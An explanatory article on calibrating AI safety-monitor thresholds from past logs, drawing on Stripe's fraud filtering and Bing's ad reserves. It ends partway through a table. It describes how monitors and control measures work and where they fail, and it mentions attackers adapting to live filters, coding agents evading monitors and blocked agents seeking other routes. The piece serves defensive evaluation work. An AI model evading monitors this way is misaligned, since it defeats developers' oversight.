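# Setting safety thresholds for AI systems from past behavior logs: what goes wrong

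## How a safety threshold is set from past records

A safety threshold for an AI system is the score or count at which an automated monitor flags a conversation, blocks an action or raises an alarm. The monitor is a program, often itself an AI model, that reads what the AI system and its users do and scores how likely that activity is to be harmful. Developers commonly set the threshold from logs, the stored records of past conversations and actions, by working out what each candidate threshold would have flagged.

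Monitors vary considerably in size and in the computing power they need. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes versions of Claude, its language model, that engineers have prompted or specially trained to detect particular violations of the company's usage policy during a conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that needs far less computing power, used in a system that guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This monitor, called a "linear probe", is a small formula that converts numbers the main model has already computed while writing its reply into a value between 0 and 1.

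A single scale can have several thresholds. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes software that scores each action of an AI agent before it happens. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a chain of actions, such as querying a database or sending an email. If the score is low, the action goes ahead. If it is in the middle range, the agent pauses while a person approves the action or the software adds a warning to the agent's instructions. If it is high, the software ends the task.

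An organisation chooses the cut-offs to stay within a budget, which is the amount of something unwanted it will tolerate. Kaptein and colleagues define their budget, B, as the expected number of rule-breaking tasks that finish anyway, so B = 0.1 means the organisation tolerates an expected 0.1 such tasks at any moment. The budget must be paired with a measure of useful work, because a system that blocks everything would have no violations but produce nothing. Other budgets limit false alarms, or limit blocked actions and stop the agent when it reaches the limit.

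An alarm level is a threshold on a pattern of flags rather than on a single case. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) compares a safety monitor with a second "canary" monitor that attackers have not trained against. Its method sets the threshold to give a chosen rate of false alarms on ordinary traffic, then alerts staff only when the two monitors keep disagreeing.

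### From a log to a cut-off

A safety threshold is usually set from a log of ordinary records. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) gives a simple example. Its log is 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, with duplicates, very long messages and conversations marked toxic removed. Each monitor scores every message, and its threshold is the score that flags the top 1%, or 100 messages.

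Much of this method's appeal is that nobody has to label the log by hand. If nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless, the share of all traffic that a monitor flags is close to the share of harmless traffic it flags. Measuring how much harm the monitor catches is harder because it requires examples already known to be harmful. Kaptein and colleagues call calibration the central open problem in their field because there are not yet enough agent records with reliable judgments attached.

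The next step is to check the threshold against known bad cases, often attacks written by a developer's own testers. Cunningham and colleagues used both kinds of evidence in a two-stage system. They set the slower, more accurate second monitor to flag 0.1% of WildChat. For the faster first monitor, they chose a threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from internal attack exercises. About 10% of traffic then went on to the second monitor. That rate would be far too high for refusing users, but a flag at the first stage only triggers a check by the second monitor.

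Applying a proposed threshold to old logs in this way is a backtest. Using the same records to choose the threshold and to test it makes the threshold look better than it is, because the choice will partly fit chance features of those records. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) measured this effect. One of the detection scores for a monitor built on the Gemma model fell by about 0.12 on average when the threshold was set on separate calibration records. An easy remedy is to choose the threshold on one part of the log and test it on the rest.

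Before letting a monitor's flags block, stop or escalate actions, careful developers run it on live traffic and only record what it would have done. Engineers call this shadow mode. The final system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of production traffic in such a trial, against 0.38% for its predecessor. Kaptein and colleagues recommend the same step for any new rule, partly because rules interact. They calculate the chance that an action breaks at least one rule as one minus the product of the chances that it complies with each rule. If each of twenty rules gives an action a 0.05 chance of a violation, the combined chance is 0.64. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore stop the action, even though the chance for each rule is far below the threshold.

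### Four numbers that describe a threshold

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of AI monitors, defines the two basic error rates. The false positive rate, which it calls the false alarm rate, is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags:

false positive rate = false alarms ÷ all harmless cases

The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor lets through:

miss rate = missed harmful cases ÷ all harmful cases

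Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the company kept a wider safety margin in its cybersecurity monitors because the model had stronger hacking abilities, and accepted that the monitors would block some harmless and borderline work.

To know how likely a flagged conversation is to be harmful, a reviewer needs the monitor's precision, which is the share of its flags that are correct. Precision depends on the two error rates and on the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful. People tend to leave out the base rate, which is a property of the traffic and doesn't change when the monitor is adjusted.

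### One million conversations

Anthropic's self-assessment monitor, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the base rate matters. After each reply to a user, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation. On Claude Fable 5, at a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

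Both figures are measured against another AI classifier, which also makes mistakes. Suppose 100 conversations are truly harmful and the stronger classifier finds 80 of them. Self-assessment would catch about 62 of those 80 and anywhere from none to all of the other 20, so its true total could be anywhere from 62 to 82 with the same published percentage. A Chinese press account, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), adds that the monitor learned its judgments from a stronger Claude model and has the same blind spots as that model. If the classifier used for comparison also has those blind spots, the comparison cannot reveal them.

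This illustration assumes that the yardstick is always correct and that 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful. One million conversations would then include 100 harmful ones and 999,900 harmless ones. The monitor flags 78 of the harmful conversations and 1% of the harmless ones, which is 9,999. Reviewers receive 10,077 flags, of which 78 are correct, so precision is 0.77%. The other 22 harmful conversations never reach them.

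A tenfold change in the base rate, in either direction, gives the following:

| Assumed base rate | Harmful conversations | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision | Flags read per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | about 8 | about 10,000 | 0.08% | about 1,280 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 78 | 9,999 | 0.77% | about 129 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 780 | 9,990 | 7.2% | about 14 |

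If each flag takes two minutes to review, a team needs about 336 hours for the middle row, or a little over four hours for each harmful conversation found. The time per harmful conversation is under half an hour in the bottom row and about 43 hours in the top row. Harm grows tenfold between the middle and bottom rows, but the number of flags rises by only 7%, from 10,077 to 10,770, so a team that watched only its queue could easily mistake the increase for an ordinary busy week.

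Base rates vary widely depending on what is counted. A forum post, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found severe cases of agents evading a monitor in 1.9% of the coding sessions it studied. With harm that common, a monitor with the same error rates as self-assessment would have a precision of about 60%. An error rate that makes a monitor nearly useless for finding rare criminals may therefore be good enough for catching a common fault in coding agents.

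No one has to read 10,000 flags one by one. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic groups the flags each night by customer organization and passes accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to its safety team. Suppose this alarm level is three flags. If an innocent account holds 20 conversations a day and each has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, it will reach that level about once in 1,000 days. An abuser who sends harmful requests all day will reach it by midday. Harm does cluster like this, since the same article reports more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer.

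The assumption that flags are independent may not hold. A security company that tests its clients' software routinely asks about break-ins, so whatever makes the monitor flag one of its conversations will probably make it flag the next. Anthropic partly addresses this with an approved list for authorized security testing, which an administrator can add to the assessment instruction.

### Why developers use logs anyway

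Despite these difficulties, logs contain the ordinary traffic that a monitor will interrupt, which no invented test set does. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* starts from real examples, but AI models wrote the rest, and the researchers had to check that their results did not depend on which model wrote the examples. Test writers also include only the innocent cases that occur to them.

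*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor for a working AI agent, with one rule that treated repeated boilerplate text as a sign of fabricated content. In an offline test, the monitor correctly classified all ten cases, six faults and four harmless ones. On its first day in shadow mode, the rule misfired on a star-rating field that about ten legitimate sources shared. Under enforcement, the same false alarm would have recurred every day. After a fix that day, 26 days passed without a flag. This is decent evidence that the monitor had stopped raising false alarms, but it cannot show whether the monitor would catch a real fault.

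Shadow mode doesn't show how attackers would adapt to a live filter. 凤凰网 reports that when Anthropic tested self-assessment as a live filter, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. When the filter blocks a message, the attacker learns which wording triggered it and tries another. Anthropic therefore runs the monitor in the background, where users see no reaction to a flag. The 78% comes from conversations with no active filter, so it doesn't estimate how many attacks a filter would stop.

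Every backtest assumes that future cases, labels and behavior will resemble those in the log, and each part of that assumption can fail. Cases change when new users, languages or tasks arrive. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of a second collection of real chats. On a million harmless conversations, that would mean up to 36,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. Labels may be missing because an earlier rule blocked the action before there was an outcome to record, or wrong because someone took a user's approval or another monitor's verdict as proof that an action was safe. The known bad cases may be unusually easy to catch, since developers write their tests after learning what to look for, and hindsight makes an incident seem more foreseeable than it was. Behavior also changes in response to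 enforcement, since a blocked agent may look for another route to the same goal, and people who learn the limit can stay just under it.

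## Card fraud at Stripe: blocked payments leave no outcome

Companies that screen card payments encountered the problem of missing outcomes years before anyone set a threshold for an AI agent. Stripe, which processes online payments for other businesses, has a fraud filter named Radar that scores every payment and blocks those with high scores. Michael Manapat, who then managed a product group at Stripe, explained in the 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* how this blocking had damaged the records Stripe needed to improve its filter.

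Stripe's model predicts whether a payment will end in a fraud dispute, so its labels come from cardholders. For example, a thief buys a stolen card number, orders a television and resells it. Some weeks later the cardholder notices the charge and disputes it, and the shop loses the money.

Manapat's account starts on the last day of 2013. Stripe's engineers train a model on payments from January to September and test it on those from October. They leave out the latest 60 days because many disputes over those payments have not arrived yet. The test results look good, so the engineers start blocking every payment with a score above 50.

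A year later the engineers trained the same kind of model, with the same input signals, on the payments of 2014. It did much worse on its October test, and worse again once it was in use. The main cause was Stripe's own blocking. The first model had stopped most of the fraud it could recognize, so the 2014 records held far fewer examples of fraud. In an abstract for an earlier version of the talk, Manapat wrote that the remaining examples were disproportionately of the kinds the old model was bad at detecting. The new model learned from these examples, but once it replaced the old model it also had to stop the fraud the old model had been blocking, of which it had seen little. This is probably why it did even worse in use than in testing. Manapat agreed that fraudsters also change their behavior, but did not think this could explain so large a drop in performance.

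### Missing labels and late labels

Outcomes that exist only for the cases an earlier rule allowed are called selective labels. The name comes from *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, whose main example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. Similarly, Stripe learns whether a payment was fraudulent only if it lets the payment through. Fraud that the filter misses eventually leads to a dispute, but an honest customer whose payment is blocked may shop elsewhere.

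Counting every blocked payment as fraud fills in the missing outcomes, but it also records false alarms as fraud. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes a simulation of a fraud system that does this. The first model learns from accurate labels, but every later model also learns from its predecessors' false alarms.

Labels also arrive late. According to Stripe's *How disputes work*, cardholders typically have 120 days to dispute a payment, and for a holiday or a concert ticket the period generally starts on the date of the event. A 60-day wait therefore misses some fraud. Card issuers also send early warnings of suspected fraud, but only about 40% of the Visa and Mastercard warnings become fraud disputes when the shop gives no refund, so a developer who uses warnings instead of disputes is measuring something different. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) says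 it can take six months or longer to confirm a possible problem after noticing it.

Waiting longer brings in late outcomes, but it never produces one for a blocked payment. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), an estimate is biased if the delay depends on the model's decision or on the label, and is otherwise only out of date. Card disputes cause a little of both problems. A payment that nobody has disputed after 30 days looks legitimate for now, so recent months always appear to contain less fraud than they did.

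### Letting a random 5% through

To judge the current filter, to try a different threshold or to train a new model, Stripe needs an estimate of what would have happened if it had blocked nothing. Its first solution was to let a few suspicious payments through on purpose. Whenever a payment scores above 50, the software draws a random number and allows the payment with a probability of 5%. Manapat illustrated the method with invented figures for one million payments:

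| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| All payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Let through | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Turned out legitimate | 890,000 | 1,000 |
| Turned out fraudulent | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Outcome unknown | 0 | 95,000 |

Precision is easy to estimate. Of the 5,000 high-scoring payments that went through, 4,000 were fraudulent. Those 5,000 were chosen at random, so about 80% of all 100,000 high-scoring payments should be fraudulent.

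Recall is the share of all fraud that the filter catches, or one minus the miss rate. Each high-scoring payment that went through represents 1/0.05 = 20 payments, so the 4,000 frauds among them represent about 80,000. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50, which makes the total about 90,000 and recall 80,000/90,000, or 89%. An analyst who forgot the weights would divide 4,000 by 14,000 and get only 29%. With the same weights, the 1,000 legitimate payments represent 20,000 out of 910,000, a false positive rate of 2.2%.

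The method costs money because Stripe knowingly lets 4,000 frauds happen. While the experiment runs, the system stops 76,000 of the 90,000 frauds instead of 80,000. In return, Stripe also gets better training data, since engineers can count each of the 5,000 payments twenty times when they train and test the next model.

Stripe still does something similar. *Transaction risk prevention*, part of its current documentation, says the company alters the reported risk score of a small subset of payments to measure false positives and recall. By default, Stripe now blocks payments that score 75 or higher on a scale from 0 to 99. Real fraud is much rarer than in Manapat's example. Stripe's *How we built it* puts it at about one payment in 1,000 and reports that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. One million payments would then include about 1,000 frauds and 1,000 wrongful blocks,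 so about half of Radar's blocks would be mistakes even if it caught every fraud.

### One log, three thresholds

Letting through the same 5% of payments at every score wastes money. A payment that scores 99 is almost certainly fraudulent, so letting it through costs money and reveals little, while a payment that scores 51 could easily be honest. Manapat's improved version makes the chance of letting a payment through fall as the score rises. He compared it to a risk team giving the engineers $10,000 a month to lose to fraud, which they should spend mostly near the threshold. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) similarly recommends favoring payments where the expected cost is low or the model's prediction is uncertain.

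This chance is the propensity, the known probability that the old rule would take the logged action. For every payment, the software must record the propensity, the score, the decision the threshold alone would have produced, and the decision the software carried out.

In the small example on Manapat's slides, six payments arrive. Two of them, with scores of 55 and 100, stay blocked and leave no outcome. The other four go through:

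| Score | Propensity | Weight (1 ÷ propensity) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1 | legitimate |
| 45 | 1.00 | 1 | fraud |
| 60 | 0.25 | 4 | legitimate |
| 65 | 0.20 | 5 | fraud |

An analyst can now evaluate any threshold by adding up weights instead of counting payments. With a threshold of 50, the filter would block the last two payments, whose weights add up to 9. Fraud makes up 5 of those 9, so precision is 0.56. The total weight of fraud in the log is 6, so recall is 5/6, or 0.83. The same arithmetic covers the other two thresholds:

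| Block above | Weight blocked | Fraud within it | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 9 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 62 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Four payments are far too few to choose a threshold with. A threshold of 62 seems better than 50, with equal recall and no false alarms, only because of one legitimate payment. The weights add up to 11, although only six payments arrived. In a large log the two numbers should nearly agree, so comparing them is a useful check on whether the software has recorded its propensities correctly.

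Engineers often compare two models by giving each a share of live traffic. If the log records the probability of each decision, they can later use it to compare many models and thresholds. They can also get the random variation by randomly moving the threshold, as Microsoft's Bing did with its advertisements.

### Why the weights work

Estimating how a new decision rule would perform from data collected under a different rule is known as off-policy evaluation. Stripe's weighting is its basic method, inverse propensity weighting. In a slightly simplified form, the formula that Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, give for it is:

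estimate = (1/n) × the sum, over all n cases, of m × r ÷ p

Here r is the outcome, p is the propensity of the logged action, and m is 1 if the new rule would have taken the same action and 0 if not. Payments are easier than most cases because once a payment has gone through, Stripe knows both what allowing it led to and what blocking it would have prevented. For counting fraud, m can therefore be 1 if the payment went through and 0 if not.

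The estimate is unbiased, which means that it is correct on average over many repetitions. Take a fraudulent payment with a propensity of 0.2. One time in five it goes through and adds 1/0.2 = 5 to the count of fraud, and the other four times it adds nothing. Its average contribution is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 1, exactly what it would add if Stripe could always see its outcome. In general the average is p × (r/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = r, whatever the propensity. (Precision and recall are ratios of two such sums, so they are only approximately unbiased, and the approximation improves as the log grows.)

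The argument fails for any payment whose propensity is zero. That payment never goes through, so it contributes nothing however often the experiment runs, and no weight can make up for it. The analyst can't detect this from the result, because the missing frauds are also left out of the total.

Small propensities are legitimate but make the estimate noisy. Each case adds a variance of r² × (1 − p)/p. For a fraud counted as 1 (r = 1), that is 3 at a propensity of 0.25, 19 at 0.05 and 9,999 at 0.0001. When Stripe's engineers plotted precision and recall over a moving 90-day window, the lines jumped about. A payment with a score of 100 might have had one chance in 10,000 of going through, so a single one that did entered the window with a weight of 10,000 and shifted the estimates until it left. Manapat recommended measuring the noise by bootstrapping, which means drawing rows from the log at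 random, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original, and then recalculating. Repeating this perhaps 1,000 times shows how widely the answers spread.

When there is plenty of fraud, even a small experiment can measure recall precisely. In the example of one million payments, letting 5% through gives a 95% confidence interval for recall of about 0.886 to 0.892. Letting only 0.1% through would widen the interval to 0.86 to 0.91, but Stripe would allow about 80 frauds instead of 4,000. The wider interval would still be precise enough for most decisions about a threshold.

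A doubly robust estimate reduces the noise by using a model to predict every outcome and the weighted log only to correct the model's errors. Suppose the model predicts a 0.9 chance of fraud for the fraudulent payment described above. If the payment stays blocked, it counts as 0.9. If it goes through, it counts as 0.9 + (1 − 0.9)/0.2 = 1.4. The average is still 1, but the two possible values are now 0.9 and 1.4 instead of 0 and 5.

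The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is unbiased if either the predictions or the propensities are right. Dudík and colleagues proved that the bias depends on the product of the errors in the two. This robustness matters most when nobody recorded the propensities and the analyst has to guess them. Stripe draws the random numbers itself and knows the propensities exactly, so it would gain only the lower variance.

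### Why a fixed cut-off cannot justify a looser one

A filter that blocks every payment scoring above 50, with no random exceptions, has a propensity of 1 below the threshold and 0 above it. Stripe could still use the filter's log to evaluate a stricter rule, such as blocking everything above 40. It already has outcomes for the payments between 40 and 50, so it can count how many frauds the rule would have stopped and how many honest customers it would have turned away. It can't evaluate raising the threshold to 62 this way, because the filter blocked every payment between 50 and 62 and their outcomes are missing.

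D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls the same asymmetry from consulting for a small-loans company. The records included outcomes for loans that officers had approved and the software would have refused, but not for applicants whom officers had refused and the software would have accepted.

An analyst can still calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose 40,000 of the million payments score between 50 and 62. The looser rule would let through between 0 and 40,000 additional frauds. D'Amour, explaining a theorem by Ben-Michael and colleagues, gives the gap between the best and worst cases as (1 + c) × the share of cases that the old rule refused and the new one would accept, where c is the cost of a wrongful refusal relative to that of a missed bad case. If a wrongful block costs half as much as a missed fraud, the gap is 1.5 × 0.04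 = 0.06 per payment, equivalent to 60,000 missed frauds in the million, and a longer log of the same kind doesn't narrow it.

Statistical corrections for unrepresentative samples are little help here. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that such corrections often fail under selective labels, even when the records include everything that influenced the decision. The corrections work by giving more weight to the kinds of cases that are scarce in the sample, but with a fixed cut-off the sample has no payments with a score of 55. An analyst could extend the trend from lower scores, but would have no evidence that it holds at 55.

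Any AI monitor that blocks every action above a fixed score produces this sort of log, with no outcomes for the blocked actions. Its developers can use the log to support a stricter threshold, but not to test a complaint that the monitor blocks too much.

### What changes when the log comes from an agent

Stripe's remedy works only if merchants can afford some fraud. In a guide for merchants, Stripe says the optimal amount of fraud is not zero, because a merchant who tries to stop all of it will turn away too many honest customers. A fraudulent payment costs a known sum. But an agent that deletes a company's only backup or publishes its passwords may do damage that nobody can price or reverse, and few organizations would accept a 5% chance of that to get a better estimate. Random exceptions are therefore hard to defend for the most dangerous actions, which are the main reason to have a monitor,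 though they remain reasonable for blocked actions that are easy to undo, such as editing a file whose earlier versions the system keeps.

Harmful actions may also be too rare for the method to work. Suppose a monitor flags 80 truly harmful actions in a month, and 5% of flagged actions are let through. On average, four of the 80 will happen. Dividing four by 5% gives an estimate of 80, with a standard error of about 39. The developer would have permitted four harmful actions and still not know whether the monitor stops 20 a month or 150.

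Manapat warned that the calculation requires independent events, but a fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row. If each attempt has its own 5% chance of succeeding, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 40%. He advised making one random decision for the whole payment session, so that all its attempts succeed or fail together.

An agent's session is much longer, and neither a random decision for each action nor one for the whole session works well. Suppose the monitor would block three actions in a session. If each has a separate 5% chance of being let through, only one such session in 8,000 runs to its end without a block, and it carries a weight of 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000. One random decision for the whole session lowers the weight to 20, but it lets the agent do everything the monitor would have stopped. A blocked agent may also change its plan, so a session that continues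 after a block doesn't reliably show what the agent would have done without one.

The weights grow faster still if the developer replaces the agent itself, because every action then needs a correction. For example, suppose the old agent chooses between two commands with equal probability at each step, and the new one chooses them with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Each step multiplies the session's weight by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 or by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.04 per step. Dividing the number of logged sessions by the average squared weight gives a rough estimate of how many equally weighted sessions the log is equivalent to. With 10,000 logged sessions, the average squared weight is about 50 after 100 steps, which leaves the equivalent of about 200 sessions, and after 200 steps only about four.

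Real agents differ by much more than this. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested the standard methods on agents that answer questions, shop on a simulated website, and carry out science and household tasks in text-based worlds. The ratios between the new and old agents' probabilities for a whole session spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. The researchers used each method to rank several versions of an agent, then compared the ranking with the results of actually running them. On a scale where 1 is the correct order and −1 the exact reverse, inverse propensity weighting averaged −0.61 and doubly robust estimation −0.15. Rescaling the weights to add up to one kept them from becoming enormous, but when sessions were long, a single session ended up with nearly all the weight.

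Liu and colleagues replace the weights with a simulator. They train a model on old sessions to predict how the environment responds to each action, then run the new agent in it and average the predicted results. This method averaged 0.82 on the same scale. The evidence is thin, since most of the comparisons involved only five versions of an agent, and in one of them the 95% interval ran from −0.91 to 1.00. A more basic limitation is that the test measured whether the simulator ranks agents correctly, whereas a developer setting a threshold needs actual rates of harm. Also, if a monitor stopped every dangerous action in the training sessions, the simulator has no examples of what would have followed.

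Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, deal with single replies instead of long sessions. They assume that people have graded a small number of an older model's replies, and that an AI judge can grade any number of the new model's. Their estimate is the judge's average grade for the new replies, plus a correction for the judge's errors on the old ones. The correction gives most weight to old replies that are close in meaning to the new ones, so it needs no propensities. In simulations, their method had the smallest error of those they compared, and its advantage held as the two models became more different.

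The same method could correct a monitor's verdicts with a few hundred human labels from last year's traffic. But similarity in meaning is a risky guide to safety. Liu and colleagues point out that software that measures meaning can rate two texts as nearly identical when they differ only by a "not", even though they lead to entirely different results. One such pair would be "delete the backups" and "do not delete the backups".

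### Getting outcomes without allowing the harm

Human reviewers can judge a random sample of the actions a monitor blocks, while the monitor keeps blocking everything above its threshold. This allows the same calculation as Stripe's without the danger of letting some of those actions through. Suppose the monitor blocks 10,000 actions in a month, and reviewers find that 400 of a sample of 500 were harmless. Each reviewed action represents 20 blocked ones, so the monitor wrongly blocked about 8,000 actions, give or take 350. A developer needs this evidence to consider a looser threshold.

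A reviewer's opinion is weaker evidence than an observed outcome. Reviewing more actions reduces the sampling error but doesn't correct mistakes that all the reviewers share. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using experts' judgments to fill in missing labels where the experts agree. That is sensible for familiar cases, but experts who misunderstand a new kind of attack in the same way will also agree.

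A developer can approximate the missing outcome by running the blocked action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system the agent works on, and checking whether it deletes files or contacts an unknown server. This works well for commands and code, but it is much less useful for an email or a purchase, where the harm depends on how people outside the sandbox respond.

Allowed actions need checking too. A cardholder has a good reason to report a fraud that Stripe misses, but there may be nobody who notices when a monitor misses an agent quietly copying confidential data, so the log can lack outcomes for allowed actions as well as blocked ones. Developers therefore have to send some allowed actions to reviewers, including some chosen at random. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers who investigate only the most suspicious claims can get the wrong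 picture of fraud. It proposes choosing claims at random, with a probability proportional to the predicted chance of fraud. A monitor's developers would want to add a minimum probability, so that an action with a score near zero still has some chance of review.

Rare harm limits this method as well. In the earlier example of one million conversations, the monitor missed 22 harmful ones among the roughly 990,000 it didn't flag. If reviewers read 10,000 of those at random, they would most likely find none. Suppose instead that 18 of the 22 are among the 10,000 with the highest scores below the threshold. Reviewers who read a random half of that group would find about nine, and giving each a weight of 2 would produce a usable estimate of about 18. If they used their other 5,000 reviews on a random sample of the remaining 980,000 conversations, they would almost certainly find nothing. That wouldn't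 show that few harmful conversations remained, because even if the group contained 200, they would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding none.

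## Advertising thresholds at Bing: varying the threshold at random

Engineers at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, randomly raised and lowered an advertising threshold, whereas Stripe kept its threshold fixed and let a few randomly chosen payments past it. The Bing engineers used the resulting log to estimate how other settings would have performed. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes the experiment and the mathematics behind it.

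For each search, Bing scores every eligible ad. The score is roughly the advertiser's maximum bid per click multiplied by the estimated probability of a click. An ad can appear above the search results, in the "mainline", only if its score reaches a threshold called the mainline reserve. Otherwise it appears in the less conspicuous sidebar or not at all. For example, an ad with a bid of $2 and a 5% chance of a click scores 0.10, so it can appear in the mainline if the reserve is 0.08 but not if the reserve is 0.12.

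A low reserve puts more ads in front of users, but users who see too many irrelevant ads learn to ignore ads or switch to another search engine. Auction theory gives the best reserve for a single sale under simplified assumptions, but it leaves out whether users and advertisers come back. Microsoft could try a new setting on a random share of its users, but such a trial typically took a couple of months, so the engineers wanted to get answers faster from their logs.

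### A correlation that reverses

Old logs can easily mislead, as Bottou and colleagues show with a question about two neighboring ads: does a strong ad at the top of the page help or hurt the ad below it? They took pages with at least two mainline ads and drew two groups of 2,000. In one group, Bing's estimated click probability for the top ad was below 15%, and in the other it was 15% or more. They then counted clicks on the second ad:

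| Top ad's estimate | All pages | Second ad's estimate low | Second ad's estimate high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| 15% or more | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

Over all pages, the second ad is clicked more often when the top ad is strong. Once the pages are split by the second ad's own estimate, it is clicked less often when the top ad is strong, whether that estimate is high or low. The type of search probably explains the reversal. People searching for something to buy click more on every ad, and their searches also tend to have strong top ads. A quarter of the second ads had high estimates on pages with a strong top ad, against 9% on the other pages.

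The split figures may also be wrong, because another hidden cause could reverse the comparison again. There are too few pages for any of these differences to be statistically significant, so the table is more useful as an example of this problem than as evidence of how ads compete.

Comparing thresholds in a monitor's log can mislead in the same way. Suppose a company sets a stricter threshold for agents that handle live customer data than for agents on test machines. The log may well show more harm under the stricter threshold, simply because more can go wrong with live data. An analyst can correct for this difference, but not for differences that nobody recorded. Varying the threshold at random avoids both problems, because a random number has no connection with the task or the user's intentions.

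Random variation also makes the software keep trying options it would otherwise drop. *Computational Advertising & Causality* (Bottou, 2013) gives an invented example with two equally common searches, "cheap diamonds" and "google", and three ads. The best ad for "cheap diamonds" is one for engagement rings, which 9% of those users would click. A crude model checks only whether the search and the ad share a word, so it scores ads for cheap jewelry and cheap automobiles higher. The average click rate falls from 4% with random ads to 3.25% with the model's choices. When engineers refit the model to the new log, its predictions look more accurate because the log no longer contains the case it got wrong.

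### Multiplying the reserve by random noise

For every page in the Bing experiment, the software drew a random multiplier and applied it to all the mainline reserves:

multiplier = ρ × exp(−σ²/2 + σε)

Here ε is a random number from the standard normal distribution, ρ is the average multiplier and σ controls the spread. The engineers set ρ to 1 and σ to 0.3, so the reserves were unchanged on average and about 95% of the multipliers fell between 0.52 and 1.74. They collected 22 million pages over five weeks in the summer of 2010.

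To estimate the effect of raising reserves by 20%, an analyst weights each page by the probability density of its multiplier if ρ were 1.2, divided by the multiplier's density under the noise actually used. This is Stripe's weighting applied to a continuous quantity. A page that drew a multiplier of 1.3 counts as 1.55 pages, and one that drew 0.8 counts as 0.58. The analyst doesn't need a model of how users decide what to click.

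The researchers estimated curves for mainline ads, clicks and revenue per page in this way. The graphs in the journal version of *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* show reserves from 50% lower to 100% higher. The uncertainty grows sharply outside the range that the random multipliers covered. Revenue is the noisiest of the three because a few very competitive searches command high prices.

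A second group of pages, of equal size, had reserves about 18% lower. The measured results closely matched the estimates for all three quantities. This comparison is good evidence that the method works, although it checks the curves at only one point, well inside the explored range. Compared with a third group without any noise, the randomized pages had slightly more mainline ads per page and no significant difference in clicks or revenue.

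As at Stripe, engineers can reuse the log to answer new questions, such as what would happen if they raised the reserve only for certain kinds of search. They can also estimate the results of a fixed reserve, even though the experiment always added random noise to the reserve. If the noise shifts a result in proportion to the noise's variance, they can remove the shift by doubling the estimate at the original variance and subtracting the estimate at twice that variance. For example, if the noise adds 1% to the number of ads and doubling its variance would add 2%, the estimates are 1.01 and 1.02 times the number without noise, and 2 × 1.01 − 1.02 = 1.00.

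### Too few data or too little variation

An estimate from such a log can be uncertain because the log has too few pages or because the random variation rarely reached the setting being evaluated. Bottou and colleagues calculate these two uncertainties separately. They first drop the few pages with the largest weights, which would otherwise dominate the result. The first uncertainty is the ordinary sampling error of the remaining pages, and collecting more pages will reduce it.

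The second depends on how much weight is missing. A full set of weights averages about 1. Suppose the remaining weights average 0.97 and a page can receive at most two clicks. The missing 3% could then add from 0 to 0.06 clicks per page. Collecting more pages with the same noise and the same limit on weights would not narrow this range, so the engineers would have to vary the reserve more widely.

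The spread of the noise therefore decides which questions the log can answer. If the new reserve is r times the current one, the average squared weight is exp((ln r)²/σ²). Dividing the number of pages by this figure gives the rough measure used earlier for agents' sessions, the equivalent number of equally weighted pages. For Bing's 22 million pages, the results with the actual noise and with noise a third as wide would be:

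| Change in reserve | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
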